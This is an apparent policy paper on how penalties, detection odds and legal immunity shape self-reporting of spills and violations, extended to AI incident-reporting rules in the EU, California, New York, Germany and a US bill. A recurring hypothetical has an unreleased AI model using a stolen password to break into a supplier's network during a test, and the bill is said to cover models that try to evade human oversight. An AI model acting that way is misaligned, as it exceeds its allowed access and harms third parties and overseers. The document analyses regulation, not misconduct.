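| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the reporter still owes $100 million | Penalty needed if prompt warning cuts that to $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,850 million | $1,050 million |
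| 10% | $850 million | $450 million |
| 20% | $350 million | $150 million |
| 40% | $100 million | none |
| 60% | $17 million | none |
| 80% | none | none |

The penalty needed to deter silence rises steeply as the chance of detection falls. A drop from 20% to 10% more than doubles it. This is a particular problem for AI incidents in a developer's internal tests, which are less likely to be detected.

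Forgiving the entire fine helps but is not enough, because reporters still have to pay damages, which in this example are twice as large as the fine. If the regulator charged reporters the full $50 million fine, the penalty for silence at a 20% chance of detection would have to be $600 million rather than $350 million. Each dollar the regulator forgives lowers the required penalty by five dollars.

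The federal penalties are small compared with these figures. If prompt warning cuts the damages to $60 million and there is no penalty for silence, the company reports when the chance of detection is at least 40%. A flat fine of $500,000 lowers that threshold by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The rule allowing fines of up to twice the loss could lower it much further. If a court accepted that silence had caused the extra $40 million of damage, it could impose a fine of up to $80 million, which would lower the threshold to about 26%.

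Summit's figures show the same weakness. Apart from the $500,000 fine for silence, the company's fines, damages and clean-up costs came to nearly $86 million. Suppose Summit expected to pay all of that if it reported, and the same amount plus the $500,000 if it stayed silent and was caught. The $500,000 would then have made reporting the less expensive option only if Summit thought its chance of getting caught was over 99%. That chance may well have been high by January 2015, since the firm at the disposal well knew how much waste was missing. But the fine for silence can have added almost nothing to the company's reasons for reporting. The possible prison term may have mattered more to its managers, since the plea agreement left prosecutors free to charge individuals.

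### When the company cannot pay

A company cannot pay more than it has, however large the fine. In the example, where the chance of detection is 20% and damages are $100 million, a company must face a total of $500 million if it is caught staying silent. If the company is worth only $300 million, silence can cost it at most $60 million on average, so it will not report if reporting costs $100 million.

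The regulator could respond by catching more violators. A one-in-three chance of detection would be enough, since a third of $300 million is $100 million. Otherwise, the reporter has to owe less. If prompt warning reduced the damages to $60 million, the company would be just willing to report. A law could also cap damages at $60 million for companies that report promptly, though the victims or the public would then bear the rest of the loss.

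Kaplow and Shavell avoided the worst of this problem by assuming that a violator's wealth at least equals the harm. Without that assumption, the best policy may be to inspect everyone. The assumption is reasonable for a major oil company with a leaking valve, but not for a small firm that could cause a disaster.

A prison sentence isn't limited by what the offender can pay, but only people can serve one, and their interests may differ from the company's. Angelucci and Han (2015), in *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime*, modeled this with an employee who can gain from misconduct, such as skipping a tedious safety rule, and an employer who can prevent it at a cost. Angelucci and Han found that if the employee confesses before any accident happens, the authority should partly reduce the employer's sanction. The reduction would lead employers who had tolerated the misconduct to encourage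 confessions, and the remaining sanction would still give employers a reason to prevent it.

An employee who confesses should get a lower sanction than he would expect if he kept quiet, and none at all if he is indifferent to risk. This leniency makes misconduct more tempting to the employee, but Angelucci and Han found that it increases overall deterrence because employers face a greater risk that their staff will confess. When the employer turns the employee in, their model instead implies that the employer should get a partial reduction and the employee should be punished in full.

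The Clean Water Act does not fit well with the idea of rewarding an employer for an employee's confession. Its immunity no longer covers companies, so the company has less reason to want the night supervisor to report a leak. But the model concerns misconduct that comes to light before an accident. When a leak is already heading for a town, the town needs the warning whether the company or the supervisor gives it.

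### Why it can pay not to look

If companies must report only the releases they know about, they have a reason not to look for them, and a heavier penalty for silence strengthens that reason. The company in the earlier example faces $100 million of possible damages, a 20% chance of detection and a $350 million penalty for silence. If it has a leak but hasn't looked for one, the penalty doesn't apply, and it can expect to pay 20% of the $150 million it would owe if the leak were detected, or $30 million. If it looks and finds the leak, it can expect to pay $100 million whether it reports or stays silent, which is $70 million more.

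This exaggerates the problem, because a company that finds a leak early can stop it before it does $100 million of damage. But the company may not expect to find anything early, and it has to pay for the search as well.

The problem exists even without a penalty for silence, because a search leaves evidence. The brewer Coors discovered in a costly review of its plant in Golden, Colorado, that beer spilled during manufacturing was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a model of companies that must search for a problem before they can fix it.

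In one of their examples, regulators have a 30% chance of detecting a problem if the company has investigated it and a 15% chance if it hasn't, because investigation produces documents and potential whistleblowers. Suppose the problem does $10 million of harm. A regulator who wants companies to fix what they find should set the fine at about $33 million, so that a company that has investigated faces an expected fine of $10 million. But a company that hasn't investigated faces an expected fine of only $5 million.

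If the repair would cost $7 million, society would want the company to find and fix the problem, since that prevents $10 million of harm. But the company would spend $7 million, plus the cost of the search, to avoid an expected fine of $5 million, so it doesn't look. If the repair would cost $12 million, it isn't worth doing, and the search only doubles the expected fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico pointed out that industry complained only about the second effect. The first effect is just as damaging, and it remains even if the regulator fines companies only for problems they should have fixed.

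### How to reward companies that look

The most direct solution is to fine companies more if they didn't investigate. In the example, the fine would be $33 million for a company that had looked and $67 million for one that hadn't, so both would expect to pay $10 million. A company could then no longer save money by staying ignorant. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, Arlen proposed something close to this in 1994 for companies that are criminally liable for their employees' acts, with fines that depend on how well the company monitored its staff. But regulators usually can't tell how hard a company looked.

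Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggested three substitutes that regulators can observe. One is how the regulator found the violation. In their example, 70% of the violators caught after investigating themselves are caught through a revealing document, against 20% of those that never investigated. The regulator could fine a company about $13 million if it found the violation through such a document and $80 million if it did not. (The article's text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its equations require one and a third times the harm.) The expected fine is then $10 million whether or not the company investigates. Prosecutors tend to do the opposite and seek a heavier penalty when they find an incriminating memo. The lower fine would also tempt companies to plant documents.

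Another substitute is disclosure, since a company can't prove what it found unless it investigated. The fine would be $10 million for a company that discloses the problem and $67 million for one that doesn't. A company that has investigated would expect to pay 30% of $67 million, or $20 million, if it stayed silent, so it would prefer to disclose. This comes closest to existing policy, but Pfaff and Sanchirico were wary of it. A company might disclose minor problems to distract attention from serious ones, and one that had never investigated might invent a moderate problem for the same purpose. They also doubted that disclosure would save as much on enforcement as its supporters claimed, because regulators would still have to be ready to inspect and to check the companies that had reasonably decided not to investigate.

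The last, which they called inverse negligence, is an extra fine for any harm that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. Criminal law usually punishes a company more if it knew of a problem and did nothing, whereas this fine would punish it more for not knowing. The regulator would have to know roughly what repairs cost, but would not have to prove what the company knew, which is often much harder.

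The Summit case came close to this last approach. The pipeline company paid $14.5 million for negligence that included failing to find the leak, and only $500,000 for what it did after finding it. Failing to look therefore cost Summit far more in fines than failing to report. This reduces the advantage of not knowing about a leak, but it does nothing to make a company report one it has found.

Lawmakers can also require companies to report before they are certain of a spill. The Kennecott ruling held that good reason to suspect a spill was enough, and the 1990 rule on liability caps includes parties that had reason to know. Under such a rule, Summit's duty might have begun by November, when it learned of the missing barrels. There would be more false alarms, but a phone call about a nonexistent leak does little harm compared with two more months of pumping.

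A more reliable remedy is to require companies to look for spills. Summit's settlement required it to install a computerized monitoring system for its pipelines and undergo outside audits. The plea agreement added a channel for employees and contractors to report concerns anonymously, and banned retaliation against those who use it. These measures make it hard for managers to stay ignorant of spills and raise the chance that the government will learn of any they hide. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 20% to 40% cuts the required penalty for silence from $350 million to $100 million.

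## Evidence on whether protection brings more reports

The theory predicts that companies will report more violations if the law forgives more of the fine, and if regulators are more likely to catch those that keep quiet. Researchers have tested both predictions, but nearly always with voluntary disclosures under EPA's Audit Policy rather than emergency calls about spills. According to Stafford's *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), EPA's only formal evaluation in the policy's first decade was a 1999 survey of a small number of companies that had used it. Most were pleased with the policy. Because the survey left out companies that had kept quiet, it couldn't show whether the policy had persuaded anyone to come forward.

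### Whether forgiving the fine brings disclosures

EPA offers the same terms everywhere, so the best comparisons are between states with different laws. In 2001 some states had laws giving immunity from civil penalties, some had audit-privilege laws, some had both, and some had neither. Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities subject to the hazardous-waste rules, 325 of which disclosed a violation to EPA that year. She estimated how a facility's chance of disclosing depended on its state's laws, controlling for its size and its record of inspections and violations.

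An immunity law roughly doubled that chance for a typical facility, from about 2 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000. A privilege law had no detectable effect. The result for immunity is unlikely to be a fluke, but the estimate was somewhat smaller and much less certain among the roughly 35,000 facilities that produce the most waste, and so could probably do the most damage. For those facilities, the true effect could be zero.

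A more basic problem with the comparison is that Stafford could not count the violations that nobody disclosed or detected. If facilities in the states with immunity laws broke more rules, they would have had more to disclose. Those states may also have had friendlier regulators, which could encourage disclosure whatever the law said.

Short and Toffel reached a similar result using different data on the Audit Policy. Their working paper *Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that state immunity encouraged disclosure, but none that privilege did. The two studies support each other, though less strongly than studies of separate programs would. Both examined immunity from a state's fines, and neither examined use immunity.

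Privilege may still change what companies do, even if they don't tell anyone. Guerrero and Innes followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 and found less toxic pollution, and less government enforcement, where state law offered privilege or a limited immunity. They think these laws encouraged companies to audit themselves. If so, companies may have used the secrecy to find problems and fix them quietly. That is a good outcome when a company replaces a cracked valve in time, but when a tank is leaking, someone needs to warn the town downstream.

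Guerrero and Innes also found that broader immunity laws were associated with more pollution and more inspections. They attribute this to broad immunity weakening companies' incentives to prevent violations. The finding is only suggestive, because states adopted these laws for their own reasons and industry-wide averages can't show which plants changed their behavior. It is still the best evidence here that protection can be too broad.

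### Whether inspections bring disclosures

The main finding of the published version, Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), was that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or if EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Stafford found the same pattern in hazardous waste. The more often inspectors had visited a facility over the previous five years, the more likely it was to disclose. Almost nine in ten facilities had no inspections in that period, and they were less likely to disclose.

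These results fit the theory, since a recent inspection makes another seem more likely. But inspectors tend to visit plants where they expect problems, and plants with more problems have more to report. Some of the apparent effect of inspections could therefore come from how inspectors choose plants.

Stretesky's *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws* found no effect of prior inspections on whether companies disclosed violations. It compared 551 companies that disclosed violations in fiscal 1999 and 2000 with 551 that EPA had caught over the same two years. The disclosers had received more inspections beforehand, an average of 0.89 per facility against 0.37, but the difference disappeared once the study controlled for other characteristics of the companies and their violations. Each additional inspection per facility then multiplied the odds of disclosing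 by only 1.04, with a plausible range of 0.94 to 1.16. Company size mattered far more, with a one-point rise on an index of sales and staff multiplying the odds by 2.58.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, the journal article from this project, concluded that agencies can do relatively little to increase self-policing. That conclusion is too strong, because the study compared companies that confessed only with companies that had been caught. Inspections can make companies more likely to confess, but they also make them more likely to get caught, so this comparison can entirely miss the effect on confessions.

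Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 plants each, and every plant is hiding a violation. Inspectors rarely visit the first group, where 10 plants disclose and inspectors catch 20. They visit the second group more often, and 20 plants disclose and inspectors catch 40. The extra inspections have doubled the number of disclosures. But a researcher who looks only at plants with known violations will find one disclosure for every two plants caught in each group, and will conclude that the extra inspections had no effect on disclosure.

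Short and Toffel instead compared disclosers with facilities in general, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know. But the choice of comparison group probably doesn't explain the whole conflict. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) describes Stretesky and Gabriel's study of Clean Air Act violations, which also compared disclosers with companies regulators had caught. The study found that disclosers were more likely to come from industries and regions with many inspections. Since that comparison tends to hide the effect of inspections, a positive result from it deserves extra weight.

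The same draft cites two studies, one by Helland and one by Laplante and Rilstone, that are closer to spill reporting because they concern reports the law requires. In both, firms were more likely to file these reports on their own pollution if regulators had recently inspected them. On balance, inspections probably increase reporting.

Harsher punishment may not work the same way. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, including 170 that voluntarily corrected their published earnings. Informal pressure from other companies in the same industry made these corrections more common, while official penalties made them rarer. This result may not carry over from accounting to chemical leaks. But Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, an account of later work by Short and Toffel, reports a related finding, that companies that have promised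 to police themselves keep the promise more because they are watched than because they are threatened.

### What companies disclose

A large number of disclosures may include few important ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations disclosed in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with violations the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. More than nine in ten of the disclosed violations were failures to report or keep records.

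| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | EPA's administrative cases | EPA's civil court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Spills | 0.2% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Violations of the Superfund duty to report a release | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Average fine, before any Audit Policy reduction | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

The two middle rows are the categories closest to dangerous accidents. Of about 3,400 disclosed violations, only about seven were spills, and three or four were failures to report a release under the Superfund law. Another 6.6% fell under the section of the Clean Water Act that covers oil spills, but since so few violations were spills, most of these must have been other violations, such as a missing spill-prevention plan.

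In an extreme example, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. Of these violations, 511 were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid, and the other 89 were failures to have a spill-prevention plan for diesel fuel. GTE's fine for the batteries would have been about $2.4 million, and EPA waived all but $52,264.

Pfaff and Sanchirico used such figures to explain why paperwork dominates. Let x be the gravity-based share of the fine, which is the part EPA can waive, and p the chance that EPA finds the violation by itself. A company that qualifies for the full waiver pays a share 1 − x of the fine if it discloses, and an average share p if it doesn't. Disclosure is cheaper when

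x > 1 − p.

Whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on the gravity-based share of the fine and the chance of detection, not on the fine's total size. A company saves very little by not filing a form, so nearly the whole fine for that violation is gravity-based. For GTE that share was 98%, so disclosure was worthwhile if the chance of detection was above about 2%. The hypothetical chemical plant without a containment wall, which saved $60,000 and faces a total fine of $260,000, should disclose only if that chance is above 23%. For a company that has put off an expensive repair, the chance must be higher still.

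The risk of lawsuits may also make companies more willing to disclose late paperwork than illegal discharges. A neighbor usually can't sue over a late form that the company has since filed, but disclosure of an illegal discharge can help a neighbor who was harmed bring a case. Pfaff and Sanchirico had no data to test their earlier worry that companies might disclose trivial violations as a distraction.

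Pfaff and Sanchirico compared companies' disclosures with EPA's enforcement cases, but those cases reflect where EPA looks, and it has good reason to look for pollution rather than missing forms. Late and missing forms may be far more common among all violations than among those EPA pursues. The table therefore shows that companies disclose different kinds of violations from those EPA pursues, but not that they are hiding serious ones. A few huge cases also contributed a large share of the total, with three, including GTE's, accounting for 1,493 violations, but the pattern held when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation from each case record.

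Stretesky found much the same. Violations of EPCRA, the law on chemical inventories and release reports, had nearly 14 times the odds of coming from a discloser rather than a company EPA had caught. Most of these violations also concerned paperwork, typically a missing annual summary of toxic releases.

### Whether companies that disclose become safer

Even trivial disclosures could be useful if they show that a company has started to look for problems. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this on facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had disclosed none but had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. They tracked the whole sample of 19,986 facilities for up to five years after the disclosure.

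Facilities that disclosed later had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, than matched facilities that did not disclose. The difference was about 0.35 releases a year, in a sample that had averaged 1.7. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities 17% less often.

Both changes appeared mainly at facilities with no recent violations. Among these, the facilities that disclosed had 23% fewer abnormal releases and 23% fewer inspections. Facilities with a recent violation had only a 7% drop in releases, which could easily be due to chance, and no detectable change in inspections. Toffel and Short suggest that audits can help well-run plants improve but can't make up for a lack of competence at badly run ones.

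That may be right, but the evidence for a contrast in releases is not very strong. If the two groups responded alike, a gap this large would still appear about 6% of the time. The journal version, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), concludes that disclosers as a whole improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted resources away from them. The evidence that regulators distinguish between the two groups is stronger. The 2007 draft also found that inspections fell most at facilities with good records.

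Stafford found the opposite for hazardous waste, where facilities with poor records gained most from disclosing violations. Disclosing a violation in 2001 cut a typical poor performer's chance of an inspection in 2002 from about 15% to almost nothing. A typical facility with a clean record started at 1.6%, so it had little to gain. Hazardous-waste inspectors may treat disclosers differently than air-pollution inspectors do. Stafford's estimate also covers only one year, and it may be less reliable than it looks because so few facilities disclosed.

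Stafford worried that, with a reward that large, a company could disclose something minor and then commit worse violations while inspectors stayed away. Toffel and Short's figures are mildly reassuring, since abnormal releases fell after disclosure even though inspections fell too. But the facilities reported those releases themselves, and a company that wanted to look clean might have reported fewer. Disclosure also may not have caused the improvement. A new safety manager might both disclose old violations and replace old tanks, and matching facilities on their past records would not reveal that.

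### From missing forms to leaking tanks

These studies include almost none of the accidents for which a prompt report matters most. EPA's Audit Policy excludes violations that caused or threatened serious harm, and the researchers could study only the disclosures that companies made.

Disclosing a violation under the Audit Policy is also a different decision from reporting a leak in progress. Companies ordinarily have up to three weeks after finding a violation to disclose it, so managers have time to consult lawyers. A night supervisor at a leaking tank has minutes and may be alone. The law already requires the supervisor to report the leak, with prison as a possible penalty for failing to do so, whereas the researchers mostly studied voluntary disclosures. They measured whether companies disclosed, not how quickly, but a report that arrives the next afternoon may be almost useless to a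 waterworks downstream.

Some of the findings probably still apply to accidents. The chance of detection should matter whether a company is hiding a missing form or a leak, and the studies of legally required pollution reports support this. The finding that immunity from fines roughly doubled disclosures is much harder to apply to accidents. The fine is most of what a company stands to lose over a missing form, but it may be a small part of the company's losses after a serious leak. The doubling also started from a rate of only 2 in 10,000, which left plenty of room for an increase. If most plants already report their serious leaks because the law requires it, immunity can add only a little.

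In some ways, an AI developer that finds misbehavior in an internal test resembles the companies in these studies more than the supervisor does. Often nobody is in immediate danger, and managers have time to decide whether to disclose. The evidence on voluntary disclosure may therefore apply better to such events than to an AI system that is already damaging somebody else's computers. In both cases, a regulator should expect companies to disclose their least embarrassing incidents first.

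Other reporting programs can't supply the missing evidence, because few agencies have evaluated them. US aviation authorities have run a program for reporting safety problems since 1975, which could offer evidence about near misses. But Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by US government auditors that neither the Federal Aviation Administration nor NASA had a formal national evaluation of how well the program worked. Its decades of use show that a program can attract reports, but not how many of those reports would have come in without the protection.

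### How to test the spill-report immunity

None of these studies tests the immunity that Congress gave to people who report spills. The 1990 amendment looks like a natural experiment, since it took all of that immunity away from companies and much of it from individuals. A researcher could compare calls to the National Response Center before and after the change, using releases covered only by the Superfund law as the comparison group, since that law kept its wider immunity.

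The number of calls would not show whether people became more willing to report spills, because it also depends on how many spills happen. Congress meant the 1990 act to prevent spills, so calls could have fallen even if people reported a larger share of them. To measure that share, the researcher would need a separate record of spills, such as slicks that Coast Guard patrols found and traced to a source by chemical sampling, and would then check how many the person in charge had already reported. The time between discovering a spill and calling about it would matter just as much, though investigators could probably establish that only for larger spills.

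An even harder problem is that Congress raised the maximum prison term for failing to report from one year to five in the same act. The loss of immunity should have discouraged reporting, but the longer sentence should have encouraged it. A drop in the share of spills reported, despite the heavier penalty, would be good evidence that immunity mattered. If the share had risen or stayed the same, nobody could tell whether immunity was unimportant or the longer sentence had made up for its loss. The Exxon Valdez disaster a year earlier had also made oil companies more nervous about spills.

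An earlier change might give a cleaner test. In 1972 the Fifth Circuit ruled in the Mobil case that companies could claim the immunity, and the Sixth Circuit did the same in 1974. For about two years, companies in Texas and Louisiana could rely on an appeal court's ruling, while companies around the Great Lakes did not know whether their own courts would agree. The penalties for not reporting were the same in both places. But many of the northern companies may have expected their courts to agree, and the Coast Guard's records from the early 1970s might be too sparse to show a difference in reporting.

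An experiment could separate effects that occur together in the historical record. Researchers could give plant supervisors a realistic account of a hidden leak and randomly vary the kind of immunity, the penalty for silence and the chance that someone else will find the leak. They could then record whether each supervisor would report it, how soon, and in how much detail. Supervisors may be more willing to report in an exercise than when their jobs are at stake, so the results would be more reliable for comparing kinds of immunity than for predicting how many people would report a real leak.

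Any of these tests should also measure what supervisors know about the law. Hazelwood swore that he knew he had immunity, but a tanker captain has more legal training than most people in charge of a storage tank. If few supervisors have heard of the immunity, a finding of no effect would not show whether it encourages reports from people who know about it.

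## What protects those who report AI and cyber incidents today

Nobody has tested whether immunity leads to more spill reports, and lawmakers writing rules for AI incidents have mostly left immunity out. AI developers in the European Union and California must by law report serious incidents, but in return they get little more than confidentiality and a statement that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Laws on computer break-ins and data leaks give more protection to those who report, as would one AI bill in the US Congress.

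These rules offer four kinds of protection. The simplest is a non-admission clause, which says that filing a report is not an admission of fault. Confidentiality keeps the report from the public. A limit on use as evidence keeps it out of a trial or a regulator's case, and a shield from liability blocks certain lawsuits or penalties. The Clean Water Act's immunity is a limit on use as evidence, and since 1990 it has protected only individuals in criminal cases.

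Suppose an engineer at an AI company comes in on Monday and finds that an unreleased model, left running a coding test over the weekend, used a stolen password to enter a supplier's network and copy files. The logs also show that the engineer's team switched off a network filter on Friday to speed up the test. A prompt report would let the supplier change its passwords and look for further damage, but it would also disclose to the authorities that the team had switched off the filter.

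### Non-admission clauses in Europe

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. These companies must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

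Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days. The deadline is ten days if someone died and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk rules on which it depends. The new dates are December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

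Article 55 doesn't say how many days developers have to report. The Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, sets a deadline for each type of harm. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If the break-in at the supplier counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would probably have five days.

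The Commission's template for these reports states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps a little, because if the supplier sued, it could not argue that the developer had confessed simply by filling in the form. But the developer still has to describe what happened, for example that the filter had been off since Friday, and the clause doesn't stop anyone from using that description against the developer.

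The clause therefore protects reporters much less than the Clean Water Act does, except that it covers companies. Developers face a further risk because the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, but the Commission can still act on it.

### Confidentiality in California and New York

The American states of California, New York and Illinois have also enacted rules for the most advanced models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January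 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor can't get one by requesting it. This offers some protection against reputational harm, which spill laws barely address. People who call the National Response Center to report a spill aren't promised the same confidentiality.

Under SB 53, the attorney general, who also enforces the law, and the emergency office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but they don't have to consider the risk that a report will help convict the person who made it. Reports are exempt from public records requests, but a supplier that sues the developer can still ask the court to make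 the developer hand over its own copy.

SB 53 does bar developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious risks and who report dangers to the authorities. The engineer who found the break-in may worry more about losing a job than about going to prison, and use immunity can't protect against that because it only limits the use of evidence.

### Limits on evidence in cyber law

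The closest working model for an AI rule is probably the US cyber incident reporting act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in critical industries to report a serious computer break-in to the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours, and a ransom payment within 24. The duty takes effect only when CISA completes a detailed rule. The Department of Homeland Security's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) proposed one, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it.

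*Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* (6 U.S.C. 681e) bars any federal, state or local court or regulator in the United States from receiving a company's incident report to CISA in evidence, whether the report was compulsory or voluntary. Opposing lawyers can't demand the report before a trial either. The same protections cover drafts, emails and other records that the company created solely to prepare the report.

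This protection is much broader than the Clean Water Act's because it covers companies as well as individuals, and civil lawsuits and fines as well as criminal trials. If spill reports had the same protection, the waterworks downstream of the leaking tank could not use the supervisor's call in its own lawsuit.

The words "sole purpose" limit the protection, and the statute gives no defense against handing over records made for any other reason. Suppose the engineer writes a memo on Monday that explains the break-in both to the repair team and to the lawyers drafting the report. An opponent could probably obtain it, along with the test logs and the messages about switching off the filter. A careful company would keep separate papers for the report and for repairs, and put as little as possible in the repair papers, which could slow the repairs.

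A separate provision bars government bodies from regulating a company, including by bringing an enforcement action, using information they obtained solely through its report. Since this covers the information and not only the document, it seems to prevent a regulator from following up the report to build a case. However, an agency that lets companies satisfy its own reporting rule by filing with CISA may use what they file. A company that files once to meet both requirements therefore loses much of its protection.

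The law is less clear about prosecutors. It allows federal agencies to use reports to investigate and prosecute any offense "arising out of" the incident. That wording isn't limited to the hackers, though Congress presumably had them in mind. Prosecutors could not show the report to a jury, but they could apparently use it to find other evidence against the company that filed it. In criminal cases, the company therefore has something close to plain use immunity, much as an individual has under the Clean Water Act today.

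CIRCIA combines this wide protection with a very weak penalty for not reporting, and it sets no fine. CISA first asks the company for the information, and if that fails, it can issue a subpoena and enforce it in court, according to the U.S. Code. A company that answers the request gets the same protection as one that reported on time. If it answers only after a subpoena, CISA may pass its answers to prosecutors and regulators. The main punishment is therefore the loss of protection, which matters only to a company that thinks CISA will learn of the break-in.

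Congress could give reporters generous protection under CIRCIA because they are usually the victims. If hackers lock a hospital's records, the hospital has done little that anyone wants to prosecute. By contrast, the company with the leaking tank and the AI developer whose model broke into the supplier's network caused the harm themselves. If another company's model broke into a developer's systems, that developer would be a victim, like the hospital. An AI law modeled on CIRCIA would protect both developers equally, although the case is weaker for the developer that caused the harm, which had switched off the filter.

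### The German rule on data breaches

German law offers similar protection to organizations that may well be at fault. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, normally requires an organization that loses control of personal data to notify a regulator within 72 hours. Under Section 42 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, prosecutors may use this notice against the organization or person required to give it only if that organization or person consents. Section 43 applies the same rule to proceedings for administrative fines.

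Under the second rule, the *Ward* case would have had the opposite result, because the Coast Guard would have needed evidence other than Ward's own report to fine him. The rule also covers companies.

The German rule is narrower than CIRCIA in one respect, because people whose data leaked can still use the notice when they sue for damages. Its text also doesn't settle whether prosecutors may use evidence they found by following up the notice. Lawyers generally read a provision in German insolvency law that uses the same verb as excluding such evidence, so a notifier can reasonably argue that this rule excludes it too.

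The German rule shows that a legislature can bar regulators from using a compulsory report as evidence without giving up fines altogether. Regulators can still impose GDPR fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, for failing to notify, and they can punish the breach itself if they have other evidence.

### Shields that cover only the act of reporting

Some provisions protect companies only from being worse off because they reported, though they look like broad protection from liability. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72. Under Article 23, the mere act of notifying does not increase the notifier's liability. Companies remain as liable for the incident as before, and the article doesn't prevent anyone from using the notification to prove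 that liability.

CIRCIA has a similar shield. The U.S. Code bars lawsuits against a company for submitting a required report, but only those based solely on the submission. If such a rule covered AI incidents, the supplier couldn't sue the developer for telling the government about weaknesses in the supplier's network, but it could still sue over the break-in. The Clean Water Act has no equivalent, though few people would sue a company for reporting an oil spill.

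An older US law on sharing cyber threat information bars lawsuits against private companies for monitoring information systems in ways the law authorizes (6 U.S.C. 1505). Similar protection could be useful for AI, because companies that must report only what they know have a reason not to look for problems. It would remove only a small part of that reason, however, since monitoring can still turn up evidence of a company's own mistakes. Congress also gave the law an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025, so companies could not rely on it for long.

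In AI legislation, liability protection has gone to auditors rather than to those who report incidents. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require large developers to undergo an audit every six months and would shield the auditing organizations from liability.

### An AI bill with an immunity clause

The closest AI equivalent to spill immunity is in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. It would require developers whose models could endanger national security or public safety to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. The Secretary would have to set a shorter deadline for cases where serious harm is imminent or continuing.

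The bill covers models that try to evade human oversight, thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and newly discovered model abilities that would help people build weapons or attack computer systems. It also covers near misses that turned out well only by luck. The engineer would have to report the weekend break-in because the model gained unauthorized access to a system.

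No one could use a developer's report against it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, but they could use it to respond to the danger. The Commerce Department could also use it to check whether the developer had met its reporting duty. Much of the wording follows CIRCIA, including the protection for records created solely to prepare the report.

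The bill seems to offer more protection than CIRCIA against the use of evidence derived from a report. It preserves liability for the incident where that liability can be established from information "obtained independently of the report". This wording is very close to *Kastigar*'s requirement of a "wholly independent" source. If courts read the bill as setting the same standard, a developer would have derivative-use immunity in criminal cases and something similar in civil ones.

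The bill doesn't settle whether evidence can be used if it would have been found without the report, a question that divided Alaska's courts over the Exxon Valdez. Suppose the supplier's own security staff would have noticed the break-in on Wednesday anyway. The phrase "obtained independently" seems to cover only evidence that someone actually got another way, not evidence they would have got. But the old spill clause also had no exception for inevitable discovery, and the Alaska Supreme Court read one into it.

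A harder problem is that the bill could block the victim's lawsuit. If the supplier learns of the break-in only because the government passes on a warning from the developer's report, its whole lawsuit arguably derives from that report. On the widest reading of the bill, the developer would then avoid paying for the damage because it reported promptly. The spill clause did not have this effect because it applied only in criminal cases. A court would probably try to avoid this result, perhaps by treating the supplier's own logs as an independent source. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by stating that victims may sue on any evidence except the report itself.

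The AI Incident Reporting Act also reverses the present spill rule on who gets protection. It protects "the covered model developer that submitted the report", which would nearly always be a company, but not the company's staff. If switching off the filter turned out to be a crime, prosecutors could use the company's report against the engineer. CIRCIA avoids this problem by keeping reports out of every trial, whoever the defendant is.

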